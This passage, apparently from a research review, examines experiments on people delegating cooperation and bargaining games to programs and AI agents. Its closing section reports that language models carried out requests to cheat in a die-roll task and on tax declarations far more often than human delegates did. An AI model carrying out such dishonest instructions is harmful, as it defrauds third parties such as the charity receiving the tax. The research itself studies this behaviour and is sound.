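| de Melo and colleagues, offers | One number | 20 tickets for a $30 lottery | The experimenters | Gets an anonymous offer |
| de Melo and colleagues, negotiation | 21 example decisions | Tickets for a $30 lottery | The experimenters | Sees anonymous counteroffers |
| Hüholt and Szech | No instructions | A $5 or $7 donation, paid for one participant in ten | The participant | Nothing about who decided |
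| Klockmann and colleagues | 30 of the dictator's own choices | About €13 in average earnings | The experimenters | Knows that an algorithm makes one decision |

The most likely explanation for the split is that people saw the machines differently. De Melo and colleagues deliberately gave their agents almost no autonomy, so a participant who typed "7" knew that the program would offer 7. Their agents closely resembled the ordinary program in Tontrup and Sprigman's control condition, which they chose because people would not hold it responsible. A person can share the blame with a machine only if she sees it as something that makes decisions, as she might see ChatGPT, so the two results may not conflict.

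Whether people chose to delegate could explain the split just as well, though. Tontrup and Sprigman's allocators chose to use ChatGPT, so those who wanted an excuse could take it. De Melo and colleagues assigned people to use a program, including many who would probably have preferred to decide for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several parties, people who preferred an AI that only advised them mostly said they wanted to keep full control.

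The interface probably explains less, because neither study let people be vague about what they wanted. Vagueness matters a great deal in the die-roll task, where 95% of people were honest without a machine, about 75% when they wrote explicit rules, and fewer than 16% when they only set a goal, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. But people may behave differently even when they can't be vague. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports that, in a study that included the dictator game, delegation changed social behaviour even when people kept full control over the AI.

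Low stakes may have made it easier to be fair through de Melo and colleagues' program, but they cannot explain why the program made a difference, because people who made their offers directly faced the same stakes. If all the tickets went into one draw per game, each was worth about a cent, so offering an extra 0.83 tickets cost almost nothing. Visibility has a similar problem as an explanation, because although Tontrup and Sprigman's recipients could see that the allocator had used ChatGPT, the control condition also had an intermediary. Visibility would matter only if allocators expected recipients to blame a chatbot more readily than a program, and the norm ratings Niszczota and Antoniou collected give them little reason to expect leniency.

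Researchers could separate the two leading explanations by randomly assigning people to make the same kind of transfer themselves, through an ordinary program, or through ChatGPT. If people give less because ChatGPT seems able to take the blame, only the ChatGPT group should give less. If all three groups give the same amount, the drop that Tontrup and Sprigman found probably came from differences between the people who chose to use ChatGPT and those who didn't.

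## Do people cooperate less when a machine plays for them?

Two research programmes have tested this directly, and their results conflict. In 2019, people who programmed a car in advance cooperated more than people who decided as they drove. In 2026, people who delegated to AI cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. But they made more prosocial choices in the dictator game, the only one of the four in which expectations about the other player cannot matter.

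### Programming a car's air conditioning

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle to act for them than when they drove it themselves. They chose whether to run the air conditioning, which makes the person in the car more comfortable but harms the environment.

This was a prisoner's dilemma with four players. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player gets 3 points from running her car's air conditioning, and each unit that runs takes 1 point from each of the four players. A player then gains 2 points by switching hers on, whatever the others do. If all four switch theirs on, each ends up with −1 point, compared with 0 if all leave theirs off.

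Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. Researchers recruited 96 Americans online, and each made ten decisions at the same time as three other people, without communicating. Half decided when the car came to a stop, and half programmed the decision beforehand. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves. With about 48 people in each half, a simple comparison is significant only if the averages differ by at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the difference in this sample was not tiny. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate its size, but larger follow-up experiments also found this effect.

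The second experiment tested why this happens. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that programming made the selfish short-term reward matter less to people. In the illustration above, a player who switches on her air conditioning gains 2 points, and the other three players lose 3 points in total. If she cares half as much about their points as about her own, their loss counts as 1.5 to her, so she switches it on. If programming halves the weight she gives her own gain, that gain counts as 1, so she leaves the air conditioning off even though she cares no more about the others than before.

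In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and programming still increased cooperation. This is evidence against the idea that delegation works mainly as a commitment device, because these participants could give in to temptation whenever they liked. It doesn't rule the idea out, since people often leave a setting alone even when they can change it.

Participants in the fourth experiment adjusted their programs to how the other players had behaved, but according to Pacific Standard, programming increased cooperation whether those players had been cooperative or competitive. The fifth experiment used an abstract dilemma instead of one about cars, and programming increased cooperation there too.

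The researchers had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on human intermediaries, Gratch explains in the press release *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies. He attributes the result to people thinking about their choices in advance. If he is right, the machine itself may matter little. This would fit the bargaining game, where people who filled in their choices beforehand rejected unfair offers about as often as those who programmed an agent.

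The experiments also let the owner control the program. Carne notes the researchers' caution that governments and manufacturers may share these decisions in practice, so the results show what owners would choose rather than how cars will behave.

### Four games with AI delegates

Terrucha and Köbis preregistered their programme, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. The only public account of the results appears to be RC Trust's summary of a conference talk, with no preprint or public registration. The summary gives the direction of each result but no cooperation rates, so readers can't tell whether delegation changed behaviour a little or a lot.

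People gave more through agents in the dictator game. This agrees with de Melo and colleagues' earlier finding that people offered slightly more through a simple program, but conflicts with Tontrup and Sprigman's finding that people gave less through ChatGPT. In the three games where both players choose, people cooperated less when they delegated. Participants kept full control over how their agents acted, so agents failing to follow instructions is unlikely to explain these results.

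RC Trust also reports that in all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. In the prisoner's dilemma, this could lead a whole population to delegate even though it leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose that people cooperate 60% of the time when they play for themselves and 40% of the time through a machine. With the payoffs used earlier (5 each if both cooperate, 3 each if both defect, and 7 and 1 if only one defects), everyone earns 4.2 on average when nobody delegates. The first person to delegate earns 4.6, because she defects more often against people who still cooperate 60% of the time. Once everyone delegates, each earns 3.8, and anyone who goes back to playing for herself while the others delegate earns only 3.4. The choice to delegate is then itself a prisoner's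 dilemma, and people who judge it by their own earnings would keep delegating.

### Less generous, or more afraid of the other side?

A principal can become less cooperative because her preferences change or because her expectations change. Her preferences are how much she values her own payoff, the other player's payoff, and fair treatment. Her expectations are how likely she thinks the other side is to cooperate. A principal who fears that the other player's agent will be selfish may tell her own agent to defect, even if she cares about the other player as much as before.

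The stag hunt is the simplest example of this. With the payoffs used earlier, a player hunts the stag only if she thinks her partner is more than 75% likely to join her. If she puts the chance at 80% but lowers it to 40% when she learns that an AI agent will play for him, she switches to the hare. She would still prefer that they both hunt the stag.

The same loss of confidence has different effects in other games. It makes no difference to a purely self-interested player in the prisoner's dilemma, who defects anyway. In the snowdrift game, she digs only if she thinks the other person is less than 50% likely to dig, so losing confidence in them can make her start digging. Fear of a selfish partner should make self-interested people more cooperative in the snowdrift game, but Terrucha and Köbis found that delegation made people less cooperative there.

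Fear can explain the snowdrift result if people also dislike being taken advantage of. Suppose that letting down a partner who cooperates feels as bad to someone as losing 6, and that cooperating alone feels as bad as losing a further 4. She then cooperates if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is above 60% in the prisoner's dilemma, 50% in the stag hunt and one third in the snowdrift game. If her estimate falls from 65% to 30%, she stops cooperating in all three, although her preferences have not changed. In the snowdrift game, she would rather risk staying stuck than dig while the other player does nothing. This is plausible, since many people turn down unfair offers in the ultimatum game even though they then get nothing.

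The table compares these explanations with the results.

| | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrucha and Köbis's results | More prosocial | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| People care less about others | Less prosocial | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| Self-interested people expect less cooperation | No change | No change | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
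| People who hate being exploited expect less cooperation | No change | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |

None of the explanations fits all four games. A general loss of concern for others fits badly because it should have made dictators less generous too. The results fit better if delegation makes people somewhat more generous, perhaps because they plan ahead, but less trusting of the other player. The dictator game would then show only the added generosity, while mistrust could outweigh it in the other three. Alternatively, people may think more strategically when they set up an agent and stop giving the other player the benefit of the doubt, which would fit the tougher bargaining that several negotiation studies found.

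Independent evidence suggests that people expect less from machines. In their group game, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that participants wrongly believed artificial agents would contribute less than people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews research on the *machine penalty*, people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. An earlier version of the group-game study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), cites March, who compared more than 90 experiments and found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present and can often exploit those players.

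The machine penalty may arise because people care less about a partner who has no use for money, and not necessarily because they mistrust it. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that in a dictator game, people who knew that a person would receive a machine's earnings were willing to share almost twice as much with it as people who had no information about who would receive them. A machine that plays for someone always has a person behind it, so this part of the penalty should be smaller if players keep that person in mind. They may not fully do so, since de Melo and colleagues found that proposers offered less to a person when a program represented her.

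The penalty may also fade once people see how an agent behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that agents built on language models could overcome it by being fair, but not by being selfish or altruistic. If the same is true of delegates, mistrust should lower cooperation most in a single round with an unknown agent, and less after several rounds with a fair one.

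### Separating preferences from expectations

The simplest approach is to ask people what they expect their partner to do. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) did this in a prisoner's dilemma in which participants chose whether to cooperate with partners labelled as humans or as AI bots. Researchers could ask the same question in a delegation experiment, but the answers would not establish that expectations caused people's choices. Someone who wants to defect for the money has a reason to say that she expected the other player to defect too, so a low stated expectation may be an excuse.

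A stronger test would tell participants what the other player did, so that they don't have to guess. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the experimenters could tell the second player that the first has cooperated. If the second player also cooperates, she gets 5 instead of 7, and the first player gets 5 instead of 1. Some participants would make this choice themselves, and others, given the same information, would have to instruct an agent. If fewer people cooperate through an agent, delegation has changed their preferences. If the two groups behave alike here, but people who delegate cooperate less when both players move at once, the more likely reason is that delegation changed what they expect the other player to do.

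Experimenters could hold expectations constant in simultaneous games too. They could tell everyone that 60 of 100 earlier players had cooperated, and that one of those 100 choices, drawn at random, would count as the partner's move. Participants should then expect a 60% chance of cooperation, with or without delegation.

It also matters which side delegates. Suppose that 60% of people cooperate when nobody uses an agent and 45% when both sides do. The drop could come from using an agent or from facing one. If 60% also cooperate when they use an agent against someone who plays in person, and 45% when they play in person against someone else's agent, the whole drop is a reaction to the other player's agent. An experiment has to test all four combinations to separate these effects, and RC Trust does not say whether Terrucha and Köbis's participants faced people or agents.

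*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) uses part of this design. Participants played several games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, once with AI support and once without. When playing without support, some made separate choices for a human partner and an AI partner. Others made a single choice without knowing which they faced. Some of those with AI support also decided whether to delegate. Adding a question about expectations and a partner whose move is already known would address most of the questions the delegation studies leave open.

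### When the machine changes the game

A machine can also lower cooperation by changing the payoffs. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, with 300 online participants who drove small robot cars by remote control. In each of ten rounds, two cars approached each other on a single road, and drivers earned up to $1.50 for arriving quickly. A driver could avoid a crash by leaving the road, but that cut the car's speed by 75%.

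This is the chicken game, another name for the snowdrift game. In an invented example, an unobstructed trip is worth 6 to a driver, giving way by leaving the road reduces that to 4, and a crash leaves both drivers with 0. If she goes straight, she gets 6 if the other driver gives way and 0 if he doesn't, so she should give way unless she is fairly sure that he will. Over many rounds, the two drivers do best by taking turns giving way, which gives each an average of 5.

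Now suppose the cars steer themselves off the road at the last moment, and that this also lowers a driver's payoff by 2. Going straight then earns 6 if the other driver gives way and 4 if he doesn't, so it is never worse than giving way. If both drivers always go straight, each earns 4 per round, and they lose the benefit of taking turns. They would do this because the machine has removed the crash that made giving way worthwhile, not out of greed or mistrust.

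The drivers behaved much as this predicts. With manual driving and no way to communicate, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. The share fell to 4.7% with automatic steering and rose to 48.6% with automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the rest to the driver. Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the technology supports people's decisions or replaces them.

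Changed payoffs don't explain all the results, though. In one version the cars had both systems, and drivers lost more time by going straight until the steering took over than by giving way voluntarily, so taking turns still had the highest payoff. Half the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" With manual driving, the messages raised turn-taking from 5.3% of rounds to 24.7%. With both systems on, pairs took turns in 5.3% of rounds with or without messages. The effects of automatic steering also persisted after the researchers switched it off, which suggests that the drivers hadn't developed a habit of taking turns. With only 15 pairs in each condition, the exact percentages are uncertain.

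Participants in these experiments still did most of the driving, so they gave up much less control than someone who has an agent play for them. As far as RC Trust's description shows, Terrucha and Köbis's agents did not remove the penalty for mutual defection, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain their snowdrift result. The mechanism could matter more outside the laboratory. If two people's assistants automatically settle every clash over a meeting room, neither person has much reason to offer the other the room.

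### Why the two programmes disagree

The number of rounds is probably an important part of the explanation. In the 2019 experiments, participants faced the same kind of choice ten times, and a selfish person who plans that far ahead can have reason to cooperate. Suppose she plays ten rounds of the two-player prisoner's dilemma against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move. She earns 50 if she always cooperates and 34 if she always defects. In a single round against a cooperator, she earns 5 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. Careful planning could therefore make the same person cooperate more over ten rounds but less in a single round.

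This fits the finding that programming made people cooperate more whether or not they described themselves as selfish. Domingos and colleagues also take de Melo's work to show that programming an agent makes people consider the long-term consequences of their choices. But rewarding and punishing others is harder in a group of four, because a player who runs her air conditioning to punish one person also harms the other two. RC Trust does not say how many rounds Terrucha and Köbis's participants played with the same partner. If they mostly played single rounds, or met a new partner each time, planning ahead would have given them less reason to cooperate.

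The interface could also contribute. A participant who programmed her car had to decide explicitly whether it would run the air conditioning, which left her little plausible deniability. Most of Terrucha and Köbis's interfaces let a principal give vaguer instructions. But vagueness should also have made dictators less generous, and they became more generous. Vagueness could still account for part of the drop in the other games. Results broken down by interface would show how much.

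The 2019 effect also appeared in the abstract dilemma, so framing alone does not explain it, although people may have felt that leaving the air conditioning off was the respectable choice. In a follow-up to the robot car study, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI assisted egocentrism* (Shirado et al., 2025) found that a realistic driving scene led people to communicate more and return favours, but automatic steering shifted their attention towards their own interests. When the two were combined, the selfish effect of the steering outweighed the effect of realism.

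Public familiarity with AI also changed between the two programmes. In 2019, most participants had to imagine sending a machine to act for them, whereas in 2026 many had used chatbots that could. Familiarity might have made people more aware that others could also be using AI to get ahead, which would lower cooperation only in games where the other side makes a choice. It might instead have made people more willing to hand over responsibility, but that is hard to reconcile with the more generous dictators. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations. Repeating the air-conditioning experiment with participants today would be a good start, particularly if half played ten rounds with the same group and the other half played only one.

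## Do groups protect a shared good better or worse through delegates?

Programs helped groups reach a shared target in one experiment and made them miss it more often in part of another. People did not use the programs mainly to avoid paying in either experiment. The second experiment suggests that people who used programs aimed for the target but hit it less precisely than people who played for themselves.

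Both experiments used the collective-risk dilemma, in which contributions help only if they add up to a target. A group that falls short can lose everything, even if its members gave generously. In the air-conditioning game, by contrast, every driver who leaves her unit off helps the group a little.

### How the game works

Four players start with 40 coins each. In each of ten rounds, they put some of their coins into a shared pool and then see what the others gave. If the pool holds at least 80 coins at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, there is a 50% chance that they all lose what they have left. Players never get their contributions back.

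A fair share is 20 coins, or 2 per round. If all four players give it, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each has a 50% chance of losing all 40 coins, so giving nothing is also worth 20 on average. That average falls to 4 if the risk is 90% and rises to 36 if it is 10%.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that the tipping point is a 50% risk of loss in a six-player version with the same proportions. The players must give up half their money to meet the target, so meeting it pays off on average only if they would lose their money more than half the time when they miss it.

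The table shows what the average player in a group of four can expect for different pool sizes.

| Coins in the pool | Coins left per player | Average payoff at 50% risk | Average payoff at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 40 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 78 | 20.5 | 10.25 | 2.05 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 92 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A near miss is the worst result, because the players have contributed almost enough to reach the target and still face the risk. It is also common. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that when Milinski and co-authors introduced the game with groups of six, most groups missed the target by a small margin. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half the groups reached it even when the risk was 90%.

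A purely self-interested player sometimes has good reason to contribute. Suppose the other three will give 50 coins in total, so she would have to give 30 to save the group, leaving her with 10. With a 90% risk, she should pay, since giving nothing would leave her with only 4 on average. With a 50% risk, she should let the group fail, since giving nothing would leave her with 20 on average. If she expects the others to give only 30, she should give nothing at either risk, because even all her money couldn't save the group. Contributions therefore depend on what players expect from each other, as in the stag hunt. Selfishness mostly affects how the group divides the cost, because players who give less than the others end up with more.

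### Choosing an agent when the risk is high

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the game in Brussels, mostly with university students. Groups of six had a target of 120 and faced a 90% risk, and each player could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per round. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, and others customised an agent by setting its five values. In another version, three people played alongside three agents taken from groups that had succeeded with customised agents.

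| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Six customised agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

These percentages rest on very few groups. Of the 23 groups that delegated, 20 reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 that didn't. Two more successes among those 12 would have raised their rate to 83%. If delegation had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The COVID-19 pandemic prevented further planned sessions with customised agents and mixed groups. The researchers also took the groups that didn't delegate from their own earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to delegate or not.

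The agents that people chose are better evidence, because 90 people made that choice separately. In the earlier version of the study, Domingos and colleagues report that the most popular agents were one that gave 2 coins every round and a "compensator". The compensator gave only if the other five members had given 10 coins (their combined fair share) or fewer in the previous round. Compared with the predictions of a model based on how people had played for themselves, fewer participants chose the agent that never gave anything, and more chose the one that always gave 4 coins. Most said they wanted to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own earnings, although people may describe their motives flatteringly afterwards.

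Of the 48 people who customised an agent, 31% made it give 2 coins every round and only 8% made it give nothing. Another 41% built a compensator, which is harder to interpret. An agent that gives 4 coins only when the others fall behind will help a struggling group but take advantage of a generous one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this behaviour mostly selfish because these players are happy to let others pay. With a 90% risk of loss, even a self-interested player has a reason to help her group. Few people used their agents to avoid paying altogether, but their choices don't show that delegation made them care more about the others.

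Delegation also made payoffs more unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Han and colleagues suggest that the inequality may explain this preference, and that it could stop people from adopting delegates even where delegates would help. People who had customised their agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one, so wanting control was probably another reason for the preference.

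The mixed groups did no better than groups of people, although their agents came from groups that had succeeded. Players in the mixed groups knew that some members were agents but not which ones. After the game, the researchers asked them whether the humans or the agents had contributed more. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people said the humans had, although the agents had given 0.33% more. In the successful groups, 48% said the humans had, although the agents had given 8.5% more.

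This is weak evidence that people expect less from machines. The 80% comes from 15 people in five groups, and the 48% is about what guessing would produce. The researchers also asked only after participants knew the result, so people in the failed groups may have answered more from a wish to blame someone than from what they had expected at the start.

### Programming an agent when the risk is even

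Terrucha and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 online groups. They used the four-player game described above, with a 50% risk. Each coin was worth 10 pence, so participants started with £4 and had £2 left if they contributed their fair share.

People who delegated filled in a table with four parts before the game started:

- how much the agent gives in the first round
- a first strategy, which sets how much it gives for each possible average contribution by the others in the previous round
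- a switch point between 0 and 120 coins in the pool
- a second strategy, in the same form as the first, which the agent follows once the pool reaches the switch point

To avoid paying too much, a participant could set the switch point to 80 and enter only zeros in the second strategy. All participants first had to pass a comprehension test.

The researchers had some groups delegate and others play for themselves. They independently varied the allowed contributions, so some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per round and others could also give 1 or 3. The table compares the groups that delegated with those that didn't.

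| | Three choices | Five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Total contributions | Higher through agents | No significant difference |
| How often members gave something | More often through agents | More often through agents |
| Inequality within the group | Higher through agents | Higher through agents |
| Groups that reached the target | No significant difference | 91% without agents, about half with them |

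Overall, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated (59%) reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of the 44 that played for themselves (84%). The result from Brussels was the opposite, but it came from less than a third as many groups.

In a threshold game, a higher average contribution can mean waste as well as generosity. With three choices, groups that delegated put an average of 92 coins into the pool in the first game, 12 more than the target. The extra coins helped nobody and cost the group £1.20.

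The number of choices mattered mainly for people who played for themselves. If someone can give only 0, 2 or 4 and wants to give slightly less than her share in a round, she has to give nothing, which looks like an insult to the others. With five choices, she can give 1. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that this small contribution provokes the rest of the group less, so they keep paying. In line with this, people who played for themselves were much less likely to be consistently low contributors when they had five choices.

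The comparison between people and programs therefore depends on how many choices the people had. People coordinated so well with five choices that programs could hardly improve on them. When people had only three, they had more trouble, and the programs did about as well. An experiment that compares delegates only with people who have few options may make the delegates look better than they would compared with people who can respond more subtly.

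### How a group can give more and fail more often

Terrucha and colleagues attribute this result to a lack of precision. Groups that played for themselves usually finished close to 80 coins. Groups that delegated aimed for about the same number or a higher one but finished much further above or below it.

Suppose four groups play for themselves and collect 80, 80, 82 and 82 coins, an average of 81, and all four succeed. Four groups that delegate collect 60, 76, 100 and 120, an average of 89, but only two succeed. With a 50% risk, the average player can expect 19.75 coins in the groups that play for themselves and only 12 in those that delegate. The groups that delegate do worse even though they give more on average and no one has become more selfish.

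Small settings in a program can cause a failure like this. Suppose a group needs 80 coins after ten rounds. Three agents give 2 coins every round, and the fourth gives nothing in the first round and then copies the others' average. The pool receives 6 coins in the first round and 8 in each of the other nine, so it ends up with 78 and the group misses the target. Four people would see after the ninth round that they had 70 coins and needed 10 more, and one of them could give 4 instead of 2, but the agents each give 2 again.

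One owner could have prevented this by telling her agent to give 4 once the pool reached 70. But she would have had to foresee the gap, and the same rule would have wasted 2 coins in a group that was on schedule. If all four owners had given that instruction, the group would have paid 6 coins too many.

Part of the result is therefore due to the form that participants filled in. An agent could react to the others' last contributions and to the size of the pool, but not to the number of rounds left. Participants therefore could not give it the most useful instruction, which is to work out in the last round how much is missing and contribute some of it. A better form might have removed much of the imprecision, so the experiment does not show that delegates in general have to be imprecise.

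Many people who played for themselves gave more than 2 coins per round early on and less later, once they could see that the group would reach the target. Agents hardly ever did this and were more likely to give a lot throughout the game. Giving more early and adjusting later keeps a group safe at little extra cost, but it requires someone to follow the group's progress during the game.

The agents' steady behaviour also obscured their owners' intentions. Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated programmed their agent to give the same amount in every situation. The rest programmed it to respond to the other players. But a conditional program also gives about the same amount every round when the others do, and two owners with similar intentions can end up giving very different amounts. An agent that gives little because the others give a lot looks just like one programmed to avoid giving. This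 is one reason the greater inequality in groups that delegated is not good evidence of greater selfishness.

### A surprise second game

After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues invited the same groups to play again. They had kept the second game secret so that people would not behave well in the first just to earn goodwill. Everyone saw what the others had earned, and people who had delegated could reprogram their agents.

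People whose agents had failed to reach the target raised their contributions, while those whose group had succeeded lowered theirs. If agents kept people cooperative only by locking them in, the disappointed owners might have retaliated at this point instead. Among the groups with three choices, the average pool fell from 92 to 80 coins, almost exactly the target.

Among groups that played for themselves, by contrast, those that had failed in the first game gave less in the second than those that had succeeded, and they were more likely to fail again. With three choices, several seem to have given up on the target. Contributions through agents were therefore higher in the first game because the groups that delegated gave too much, but higher in the second because some of the groups that didn't delegate stopped contributing.

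The researchers think people who delegate may see a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal, or may stay calmer because they decide in advance. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment has three weaknesses on this point.

People who delegated saw how the other members had programmed their agents. Someone whose group had failed could learn that the member who gave least had told her agent to give more if the others fell behind. People who played for themselves had no such evidence of good intentions. Seeing the programs may therefore be what made people who delegated more forgiving. If the programs were kept private, they might be just as vindictive as people who played for themselves.

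Chance could also produce some of the pattern. Groups failed if their agents happened to give too little and succeeded if their agents gave enough. If everyone had reprogrammed their agents at random for the second game, the failed groups would have tended to give more than before and the successful ones less. Chance doesn't explain why people who played for themselves behaved differently, but it makes the rise in giving after failure weaker evidence that people were correcting a mistake.

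Only 7 of the groups that played for themselves failed in the first game, compared with 29 of those that delegated. The claim that people turn bitter after failing without a delegate is therefore based on 28 people.

Giving up might also have been sensible for a group that had just paid 75 coins for nothing. With a 50% risk, a group that contributes nothing earns as much on average as one that hits the target exactly, and more than one that narrowly misses. With a 90% risk, contributing nothing would cost each member an average of 16 coins compared with hitting the target exactly, so an experiment with a high risk and a second game would be a better test of whether people who delegate are more forgiving.

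### Mistakes in the program and mistakes in play

People who play for themselves make mistakes too. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare how much each kind of mistake harms a group. The model simulates the six-player game with a 90% risk in a population of 100 players, who tend to copy the strategies of higher earners.

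Each player intends to follow one of five strategies: giving 0, 2 or 4 coins every round, matching what the others gave on average, or giving more when the others give less. Players make mistakes with a fixed probability, and the kind of mistake depends on the version of the model. A person who plays for herself may give the wrong amount in any round, one who programs an agent may enter the wrong number for any of its four settings, and one who picks a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one. The agents follow their programs without error.

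All three versions give the same results when there are no mistakes. Mistakes make every group succeed less often, but programmed agents succeed more often than people when the probability of a mistake is below about 16%, and ready-made agents do so up to about 45%.

Ready-made agents do well partly because choosing one leaves fewer chances for error. Six people who play for ten rounds make 60 decisions. If each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, the group makes no mistakes in only about 5% of games. Six people who each pick an agent make only six decisions, and at the same error rate all six are right about 74% of the time. Picking the wrong agent is also often harmless. For example, if everyone else gives 2 coins per round, an agent that matches the others and one that compensates for them both give 2.

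Programmed agents have an advantage because the strategy of never giving spreads through the population more slowly when mistakes are in the program than when they are made during play. Even rare mistakes during play make it spread quickly. Groups in which everyone intends to follow the same cooperative strategy succeed about equally often with either kind of mistake.

In the model, contributions also follow a different pattern from success. People who program agents give more than people who play for themselves only if the probability of a mistake is below about 10%. Between 10% and 16%, they give less but succeed more often. In the first game of the 2025 experiment with three choices, by contrast, they gave more but did not succeed more often.

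When players in the model can choose whether to delegate, most delegate to ready-made agents up to a mistake probability of about 38%, but to programmed agents only up to about 9%. In Brussels, by contrast, participants who had customised their agents were more willing to delegate again than those who had used ready-made ones. The model's players care only about payoffs, whereas real people may also enjoy having control.

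The model leaves out the main advantage people had in the 2025 experiment, which was that they could correct mistakes. A person who gives too little in round three can give more in round four, and her group can make up a shortfall at the end. Terrucha and colleagues also assume that a person is just as likely to enter a wrong setting as to give the wrong amount in a round, though they say no experiment yet supports any particular assumption about this. Programming an agent for a game one has never played is probably harder than choosing one of three amounts, in which case the model is too favourable to programmed agents.

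Group size may help reconcile the two experiments. The range in which delegation does better is narrower in smaller groups, which is consistent with programs doing better in the groups of six than in the groups of four. But the experiments also differed in risk, participants and agent design, so group size can't be singled out as the reason.

### How far this carries over to language models

The agents in these experiments were short lists of numbers. Their owners had to decide exactly how much to give in each case, so they had almost no plausible deniability. In the die-roll task, people cheated far more when they could set a vague goal than when they had to write explicit rules. The same people who entered fair numbers in a table might ask a chatbot to "save me as much money as you can" without asking how. The experiments are therefore good evidence only about people who have to spell out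 their choices.

A list of numbers also does only what its owner entered, so it shows researchers what she chose. A language model's choices also depend on its own tendencies. Huynh and colleagues had five models play the six-player game without human owners, at risks from 0% to 100%. Four gave about the fair share of 20 coins at every risk above zero. Four also gave when the risk was zero, although contributing then only lost money.

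The standard instructions did not tell the models what to aim for. In one variation, the researchers told them that only their own cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.3 coins on average instead of 18, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 1.4 instead of 20. But with a 10% risk, both still gave about 20 coins, even though keeping everything would have earned them 36 on average. This could reflect extreme caution or a habit of splitting costs equally. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that went from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk.

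One of these models might therefore contribute fairly even if its owner gave it a selfish instruction, so a group's success through such delegates would not show that their owners had been prosocial.

Language models could in principle avoid the imprecision that hurt the programmed agents by reading the history of the game and working out what is missing before the last round, but some did this badly. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 coins per round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, so groups made up entirely of it reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when a single Qwen3-235B agent replaced one member, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Grok 4.20 also always succeeded, but they contributed so much that each member kept only about 5 coins on average.

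Huynh and colleagues did not show the models a running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the overpayment. They also tested only one model from each company, of the kind a business might use to run many agents at once. More capable models may coordinate better. But even if every agent adds correctly, a group that aims for exactly 120 coins will fall short if one agent stops paying in the final round.

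## Do AI agents carry out selfish instructions that people would refuse?

When Köbis and colleagues gave people and language models the same requests to cheat, the models were far more likely to cheat fully. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones range from always refusing an illegal order to always obeying it. When instructions are vague, the model has to decide how selfish to be, and people are bad at guessing what it will choose.

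### The same requests to people and machines

In the die-roll task, refusing to cheat cost human delegates money. Each delegate handled four instructions, and the researchers drew one for payment. They paid 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal had wanted. If the principal had wanted ten sixes, a delegate who obeyed earned 50 cents, while an honest one earned 10 cents because only two of the ten rolls were sixes. Honesty therefore cost 40 cents if the researchers drew that instruction, or 10 cents on average.

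About half of the human delegates who received such requests reported honestly anyway. Their *compliance*, the share of instructions of a given kind that delegates carry out, was about 40%. Compliance was 98% for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 79% for Llama 3.3, and roughly 95% for the models overall. The models had no money at stake and no guardrail, which is a message or rule that developers add to stop an AI system from carrying out certain requests.

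Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison using a tax-reporting task. Principals earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of the amount they declared would go to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring nothing. The table shows how delegates responded to each kind of request.

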